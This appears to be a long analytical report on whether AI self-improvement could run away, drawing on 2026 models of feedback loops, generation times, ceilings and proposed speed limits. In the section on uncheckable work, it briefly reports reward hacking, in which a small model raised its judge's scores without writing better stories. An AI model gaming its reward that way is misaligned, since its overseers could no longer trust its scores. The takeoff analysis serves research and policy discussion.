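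Capability is harder to measure, because no public list covers all the tasks in AI research and shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The result is capability returns of 3.45.

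That figure is less reliable than it looks. The calculation relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. It also assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. But deciding which line of research to pursue may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times:

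| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so the loop runs away | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns, so either condition could fail.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a runaway. Even someone who fully accepted the model couldn't get a precise probability from data this poor.

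The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency returns are the smaller of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop runs away, compared with only 24% for knowing the other five inputs together. The loop never runs away in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore help a great deal by publishing how quickly the cost of running a model of constant ability is falling.

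Mildly superhuman AI could presumably do every research task, so the capability condition would no longer matter. Only the efficiency condition would remain, and it is the one close to the threshold. Tadepalli cautions that the model isn't suited to full automation, and treats AI that outperforms the best researchers at a task simply as more efficient at it. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a self-improvement loop could meet both conditions and still slow down for lack of chips to test new ideas.

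### Multiplying the links of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a particular formula for how people, AI and compute combine. They divide the loop into three links and ask how strong each one is:

- how much research effort improves algorithms, which is r
- how much better algorithms raise AI capability
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. Because they multiply, a single weak link can stop the acceleration. A lack of chips for experiments or of people for tasks AI can't do would weaken the third link, and a lack of good training data would weaken the second.

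They make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. On past trends, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 ECI points. With these figures, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%.

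Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they guessed in the company's survey, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9% on average, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect later points to add more than earlier ones, so the latest points may have added more than 9%.

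The threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate of r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's higher figure for language models, a gain of about 8% per point would be enough. The calculation is a reasonable way to track the loop over time, but we can't yet use it to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

A loop that passed the threshold might later fall back below it. This could happen if AI can improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, and the rest come to use most of the compute. AI might also get much better at AI research and other work with easily checked results without improving as much at anything else. The loop could then accelerate while AI improved slowly at messier kinds of work.

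Cunningham and colleagues see some evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy improvements quickly. In METR's comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent found its first gains cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Interviews with human contributors suggested that they could keep making improvements for about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agent's results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

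The shortage of compute might not last either. Cunningham and colleagues show that spending AI revenue on more chips could push the system past the threshold even when the software loop alone falls short. This feedback would be slower, and it depends on things outside the laboratory. In the United States, for example, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

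In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham considered ways an acceleration could fizzle out. These included shortages of data, compute and experiments, and AI that improves only at certain algorithms or only at research. They didn't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

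## What could stop progress just above the human level

Rising difficulty and scarce compute could slow self-improvement at any level of ability, so they don't explain why it would stop just above the human level. A ceiling there would be an odd coincidence unless it were connected to people. It might be, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from and often decide which answers count as good.

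### Six kinds of ceiling

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six limits that could stop self-improvement. Ord points out that an explosion could end far below the limit of intelligence itself, though people often assume it would end only there. The paper doesn't estimate how far above human level each limit lies, but some are more likely than others to be close to it.

| Limit | Why progress would stop | Could it lie just above the human level? |
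|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | On some tasks |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star | No |
| Type of hardware | Silicon chips reach their best possible design | Unlikely |
| Type of algorithm | Neural networks reach their best possible design | Possibly, in some fields |
| Training data | The data lack information that the AI needs | Yes, for some skills |
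| Earlier limits | A weakness in the starting AI stops it from building a better one | Yes |

Human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. A data centre uses millions of times as much, so it would be surprising if limits on resources or hardware stopped progress just above the human level. Limits from the training data or the starting AI are more plausible, because both depend on how people built the system.

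### Learning from human examples

A language model first learns to predict human-written text. This training rewards it for writing what a person would have written, including any mistakes. Newman therefore argued in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that human-written text was fundamental to language models but unlikely to take them past human ability.

Written text also leaves out much of what experts know. Newman quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who kept finding questions that no website or book answered well, even though some expert knew the answer and had never written it down. Some experts, such as a master chef, may be unable to explain what they do.

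Even so, a perfect imitator would have an advantage that no human polymath has ever had. As one of Newman's readers pointed out, it would have human-level skill in every field and would have read everything. Connecting ideas from distant fields might take it somewhat beyond the best specialists. If imitation were the only way to learn, this mildly superhuman level might be about as far as AI could go.

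Game-playing programs can also learn without human examples. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. It played against itself, searched ahead to find better moves than it would have chosen without searching, and trained on the results. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

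Self-play works well in Go because the rules determine who won, so the program needs no human judge, and because its opponent improves along with it, so the games never become too easy. Neither is true of most work. Another of Newman's readers observed that good training data are much easier to produce for Go than for open-ended problems, or even for folding laundry.

Language models can learn from their own work in a similar way. Newman, crediting Jeremy Howard, notes that developers already train some models on the output of others. A model can use extra computing power to reason through a problem, or write several answers and pick the best, and its successor can learn to give the better answer straight away. This could continue past the human level as long as something can reliably tell better answers from worse ones.

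### Mathematics in 2026

Better answers are easiest to tell from worse ones in mathematics and programming, where developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If the program compares the attempt with a known solution, somebody had to solve the problem first. But a proof checker only confirms that each step follows from the previous ones, so it can approve a proof that nobody could have found unaided.

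In 2026, AI helped solve famous problems that had no published solutions it could have copied. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains that such a map can be undone close to any given point if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. In July, Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

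The Riemann hypothesis, a much more important problem, dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

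Hardly anyone had expected this proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Checking proofs has also become much faster. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, filled 166 pages. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), John D. Cook guesses that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to turn a paper of that length into a formal proof. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify it in Lean. Cook's estimate is rough, but even if it is ten times too high, problems that once took too much labor to check by computer can now be checked quickly. Cook thinks the same methods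 could confirm that a set of security policies is consistent, for example.

These results rule out a ceiling at the level of the best existing mathematics, at least for people and AI working together. They are less informative about AI working alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof, 900 pages in draft, without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, one person solved the problem unaided at about the same time.

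The quantity of AI's work is harder for people to match than its quality. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. This is good evidence that AI can now produce more mathematics than people can, and faster, however the quality compares.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most tasks have nothing like a proof checker. If people judge the answers instead, their judgement may limit how much a model can learn. People can often recognise a better story or plan than they could produce, so training on human judgements could take AI past the best human work. The training would stop helping once people could no longer tell which of two answers was better. This is a more specific reason to expect a ceiling just above the human level than the general claim that progress gets harder.

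Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second AI model uses to score each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate some wrong rewards, but warns that rubrics make the result depend strongly on the quality of the scoring model. In one experiment in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have definite answers worked better than either method alone.

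The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from its judge without doing better work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) reports this in Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the model's training score kept rising, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps.

The researchers then tried adding grading criteria during training. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs, at first on only one criterion. Every 100 steps the researchers added another and gave it half the total weight so that the model would concentrate on it. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. A version of the method also improved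 the model's answers to health questions.

This shows that an early plateau can come from the training method rather than the task, but not that the new method would work above the human level. The model was small, and its judge never improved. On a separate writing benchmark, the model scored 80.9 with the new method, hardly more than the 80.3 it reached with a fixed rubric. The original model had scored 77.0.

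Another result from the same work is more encouraging for self-improvement. Motwani and colleagues had two small models each write several stories and choose the best. The chosen stories were better than a single attempt, and the larger model gained more from choosing. If that trend continued, better models would also have more to learn from their own judgement, but two small models are far too few to establish it.

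Some results in AI research can be checked objectively. A company can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, or whether the model passes more tests. It is harder to measure whether a model has become wiser, or whether a line of research will produce useful results in two years. A lack of checkable answers might therefore hold back other abilities before it holds back self-improvement.

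AI could also run out of tests to learn from, since a model that passes all of them learns nothing more from them. But human researchers already deal with this by writing harder tests, and AI that matched the best researchers should be able to do the same. Mathematics in particular will always have harder problems.

### An exam that people find easy

The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work doesn't explain all of AI's weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the exam from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right, typically in about a minute. The questions form 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of one question.

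The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four versions correctly four times each for only 85.8% of the question families. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, caused 73% of all wrong answers.

Extra reasoning barely helped with visual questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass rate on the strict test of 66.8% at low effort and 69.9% at high effort, whereas on the mathematical and rule-following families its rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. So a model can't necessarily make up for weak perception with strength in mathematics. Williams raises the broader possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and coding.

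The exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people, though. People answered only one version of each question, and only once, so their consistency is unknown. They got 90.8% of those questions right, fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hardest. People and models differed most in the kind of mistakes they made. People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on pictures, while the models did the opposite.

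The visual questions have definite answers that a computer can score, so their difficulty can't come from a lack of checkable answers. It doesn't seem to be a fixed limit either, since Claude Fable 5.1 passed the strict test on 30.5% of the visual families and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed on 62.4%.

The pattern of errors is more worrying for a self-improvement loop. Models from different companies tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed on the same version and made few mistakes on the other three. If AI systems share blind spots, they may not notice them when they check one another's work or design their successors. This is one way Ord's "earlier limits" could arise. People could still catch the mistakes on this exam, but they would be less likely to catch a blind spot in research they don't understand.

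### Complexity, chaos and slow experiments

Newman's other possible limit is complexity. A more intelligent system would have to keep more facts in mind and handle subtler connections between them, which might at some point become extremely hard. Ord also allows that a system's own size or complexity could stop it from improving long before it approached any ideal design.

There is no evidence of a limit near the human level on how much complexity AI can handle. How much people can hold in mind at once depends on the human brain, and a computer's memory can be much larger. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is already far too big for anyone to hold in mind. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which passed the checks. AI can evidently build very complicated, coherent things, at least when a checker can catch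 each mistake. The proof is weaker evidence about work in which mistakes go unnoticed.

Extra intelligence helps little with some problems. Even a perfect chess player will lose from a bad enough position. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. A cleverer forecaster can't recover information that the measurements don't contain. Other questions need slow experiments. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, more thought can improve its design but can't make it faster.

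On tasks like predicting next month's weather, AI might remain only slightly better than people however intelligent it became. That would limit its power, but it wouldn't necessarily stop self-improvement, which doesn't depend on such predictions. Slow experiments do affect AI research, but like a shortage of compute, they mainly limit the speed of progress.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

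*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three possible outcomes for an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself by running on more hardware, thinking faster or improving its algorithms. In an "intelligence fizzle" the returns soon die away, in an "intelligence combustion" they sustain roughly exponential growth, and in an "intelligence explosion" they produce much faster growth.

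The argument that self-improvement would fizzle assumes that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. If an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself, it gains the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.908 units. If that gain is added to the original 1,000 units, the next round returns the log of 1,006.908, or about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. But the returns level off only because each round starts from the same 1,000 units. An AI that kept working would accumulate units, and since a logarithm has no upper limit, its performance would keep rising, though very slowly.

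Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against progress leveling off. The steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans each brought a large gain in mental ability, and the second did not take ten times as long as the first. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort, the second step should have taken much longer.

People invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve itself, so Yudkowsky expects its abilities to grow much faster than humanity's have.

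The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but Yudkowsky himself calls this short version incredibly oversimplified. Time alone is a poor measure of the total selection for intelligence, which also depends on population size and on how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Improvements that were easy for evolution may be hard for engineers, or the reverse. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can study how that happened. People would therefore observe a successful history even if most lineages got stuck. Most importantly, the evolutionary record ends at the human level, and the dispute is about what happens above it.

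There is some reason to doubt that human brains are close to a general limit on intelligence. They had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food that people could find, and neither constraint applies to a computer. Bostrom has argued that people are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one soon after they became able to. On that view, the human level is where civilisation becomes possible, and there is no reason for intelligence to become especially hard to increase just above it.

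These points count heavily against a complexity limit near the human level, but much less against a limit set by training data. A language model could get stuck near that level because it had learned from human text and human judges, even if a system that learned differently could become far more intelligent.

### Speed and copies

AI could also outperform people without being smarter than the best of them. In the comments on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Kokotajlo said he would call an AI superintelligent if it were exactly as good as the best human at everything, but thought a hundred times faster and ran as a million copies with shared memories. Human history offers some support for this, since people have advanced their knowledge and technology enormously over the past few thousand years with much the same brains.

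How much the copies would add is uncertain. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, millions of copies of von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one. The evidence on duplication points to a larger gain. In the Stockfish chess data, λ was low, at about 0.39, but if it held for a million AI researchers, they would still make progress about 220 times as fast as one, provided they had enough compute for their experiments. Nobody has data on research at close to that scale.

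Running many fast copies of an AI might help find a way around a ceiling on the quality of each copy's ideas, even though it wouldn't remove the ceiling. If today's models levelled off because of how they learn, vast numbers of mildly superhuman AIs could look for a better way to learn. Newman thought AI might advance in a series of S-curves, each flattening until a new idea started the next. These AIs might find the next idea much sooner than people would.

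## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a million fast AI researchers would have to wait for a training run to finish before they could use the new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time between an improvement in AI and its use in building the next system the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Continuous growth laws leave out this delay because they assume that every small gain immediately helps further research.

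### From seconds to decades

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds and start using the new version immediately. When Forethought compared these delays in 2025, pretraining a new model took about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one took much less. Manufacturers can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they need about a year to double the number of AI chips in existence. A new chip factory takes years to build. Ord thinks a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's best chips, would take decades.

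The fastest improvement loops achieve little by themselves. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the underlying model would stay the same. Further progress requires training a model, which makes each round take weeks or months.

Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is different from doubling time. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but its rounds are half as long. The difference matters in the fastest scenarios, such as Forethought's example with an r of 3, where the fifth doubling of software efficiency takes less than five days. Gains can't build on one another that quickly if each has to wait for a three-month training run, although a single run might deliver several doublings.

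### Why a singularity requires ever shorter rounds

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year. It becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive only once a year, with each round adding A², the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date.

If each round of improvement takes a year, the total gain over any finite period is finite, whatever formula the gains follow. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the period, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

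A singularity is possible if the rounds keep shrinking towards zero. Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to keep Moore's law going. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is

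2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The example assumes that every part of a round speeds up along with the researchers, including the manufacture of the chips.

Ord's general result concerns any loop that improves in separate rounds. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, capability reaches a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
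- Capability eventually passes every level if the rounds continue for ever.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Newman's series, for example, has a ceiling, so it can't reach a singularity however short its rounds become.

The second condition is easy to meet because the gains can shrink. In the slowing loop described earlier, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, capability would pass every finite level within two years. But the 26th round would have to take less than a second, and by the end of it capability would have risen by only 46% in total.

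The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length is the harmonic series, which grows without limit. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the boundary is. A loop whose rounds shrink as 1/n does not reach a singularity, even if each round multiplies capability by 2^A. A loop whose rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, does reach one, even though the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

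The comparison also gives good reason not to be reassured by the absence of a singularity. If both loops start with a capability of 1 and a round of one year, then after about two years the capability of the first loop, which has no singularity, is a number with more than 600 digits. The second loop's capability has roughly tripled by then, and its singularity is about a century away.

Ord concludes that when improvement happens in separate rounds, growth is by default faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Such growth is a rare special case in the usual continuous equations. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

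### When rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, the first four rounds would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later round would also take 3 months. Computing speed would be 32 times its starting level after four years, 512 times after five and 8,192 times after six. Growth would then be exponential instead of reaching a singularity, though speed would still increase 16-fold a year.

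Ord finds a sequence of four phases plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates.
3. The rounds approach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, and growth fades into a plateau.

The third phase depends on each round improving capability by a constant proportion. If each round added a constant amount instead, capability would eventually rise in a straight line.

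Only the second phase is a runaway. It could end while AI is still far below any ceiling, because the rounds can't get any shorter. The third phase might not last long either. If each round took a month and doubled software efficiency, a millionfold improvement would take only 20 months.

Self-improvement could also be dangerous even if research didn't keep accelerating. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times as fast and never speeds it up further, so each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. Safety researchers, company managers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. A company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress, which could make it much easier for one company to win outright.

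### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R_AI = χa/h

- The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
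- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of this benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- The hardening rate, h, measures how much harder further research becomes as AI improves. (Burtsev writes it as σ, which here stands for the elasticity of substitution.)

Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. On that scale, if AI does all the research in Jones's equation, a is λ and h is β, so R_AI equals r, the returns to research, if none of the benefit is lost along the way. Burtsev's version is more general because all three quantities can change as AI improves.

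Suppose an unexpected discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If R_AI is above 1, this lead grows with each round. If R_AI is below 1, the lead shrinks, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner.

In the simplest version of the model, more chips, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing R_AI, because they speed up the feedback and the arrival of harder problems equally. Progress can therefore be very fast even when R_AI is well below 1.

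A company could also cross the threshold without noticing. Suppose rising difficulty would shrink a small lead by 63% in a year without feedback, and an improvement takes six months to help with further research. The lead would then shrink by about 3% a year if R_AI were 0.95 and grow by about 3% a year if it were 1.05. Nobody could see this difference in a graph of benchmark scores. Burtsev argues that researchers need to measure the feedback itself, including how much research productivity rises as AI improves and how much of the benefit reaches the next model.

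The six-month delay also limits how fast runaway self-improvement can go. However many chips and researchers a company adds, a small lead can't grow by more than a factor of R_AI during each delay. If R_AI is 2, the lead can double at most every six months. To go faster, the company has to shorten the round or strengthen the feedback. This agrees with Ord's result, although Burtsev's equation is continuous.

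### How a runaway phase can end by itself

Burtsev assumes that each approach to building AI has a limit and that research gets harder without bound as AI nears that limit. If so, the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1, however high it was. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another runaway phase, so there might be several such phases with slower progress between them.

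The limit is an assumption, as in the other equations with a ceiling. But a runaway phase can also end without a limit, if difficulty starts growing faster than the feedback does.

Burtsev simulates several cases in which capability starts at 0 and has a limit of 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability, arrives at 0.5, and superintelligence at 0.8. The delay is six months in every case, and only the recursive gain varies. The peak values below follow from Burtsev's settings.

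| Case | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak runaway | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one. Even smooth scaling, which never gets near the threshold, makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. In the weak runaway scenario, R_AI starts at 0.75, rises just above 1, and falls back below it well before AGI arrives, but the company keeps the lead it gained in the meantime.

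Crossing the threshold doesn't cause a sudden change. If the recursive gain in the weak runaway were a tenth lower, R_AI would peak at 0.95 and there would be no runaway. By Burtsev's equations, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would grow only from 11.8 years to about 14. So the strength of the feedback may matter more than which side of the threshold AI research is on.

These durations are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fit surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured the recursive gain, the operational closure or the hardening rate.

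Burtsev also extends the model to several companies. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each one's discoveries contribute another 0.4 to the other's progress, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, enough to sustain a runaway that neither could sustain alone. In one simulation, three such groups share their discoveries freely and put in 20% less effort than the baseline. They get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories and 4.4 years for competing blocs of countries. Measuring the feedback inside one company might therefore miss a runaway across the industry.

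### Slower loops after software stalls

If the software loop stalled at a mildly superhuman level, progress might resume through better chips and more factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the software loop with these slower loops. Its estimates, which it calls very rough, ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
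|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Updating factories and making new chips (many months) | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | About 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The three types of explosion differ in how many of the loops they need. A software explosion needs only the first. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build the factories and mine the raw materials too. Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together could sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together could.

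Forethought gives the slowest loop the best odds because robots can multiply. If robots can build everything they need, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. Any improvement in their design then pushes the loop past the threshold, unless raw materials become too scarce. Forethought bases its odds for chip technology on a record much like that of Moore's law, though the research inputs behind that record included equipment as well as researchers.

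In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software progress is rapid at first but slows after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which Forethought estimates is about the size of the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The slower loops take over later and eventually make progress extremely fast. An observer during the lull might conclude that AI had levelled off. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology never sustain acceleration by themselves, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024. In the "rapid" scenario, the software loop makes AI at least a millionfold more efficient, and AI then shortens the delays in the other two loops so much that progress hardly pauses.

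Progress in hardware could also lead to progress in software. Better chips may allow new kinds of software, and more chips would let researchers test ideas that help only at large scale. But if AI stalled because people couldn't judge its work, or because its training data lacked something essential, more chips alone might not help.

Hardware rounds could also get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in computing power requires a larger project, which takes longer to plan and complete. Investors are also likely to proceed in smaller steps and wait for returns before spending more.

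That forecast concerns factories and data centres that people build. Forethought thinks advanced robots might eventually build them far faster, and notes that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day. It considers a daily doubling of effective compute at least conceivable at the theoretical limit, which would be about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Flies show that matter can copy itself that fast, but they are weak evidence about chip factories because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

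### Making rounds longer on purpose

Developers can also lengthen the rounds deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

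Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version of this, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

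Anthropic's 14-day wait could matter more than its six-week pause. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements.

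A waiting period slows progress proportionally more when rounds are shorter. Adding 14 days makes a three-month round about 15% longer but a one-week round three times as long. A wait in every round would also set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out a singularity.

A minimum of 14 days would still allow extremely fast growth. If each round doubled capability and only the wait took time, 26 rounds would fit into a year, enough for a 67-million-fold increase. With a 90-day wait, the increase would be 16-fold. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. If a runaway needed only six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

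## What AI progress in 2026 shows about the loop

A compulsory wait matters more if AI is already speeding up its own development. Until the autumn of 2026, nearly everything outsiders knew about that speedup came from the companies' own statements. Then METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI published data on how well its base models had predicted text since 2022. Both sources show progress speeding up, but the cause is much less clear, and a strengthening loop is only one possibility.

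### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

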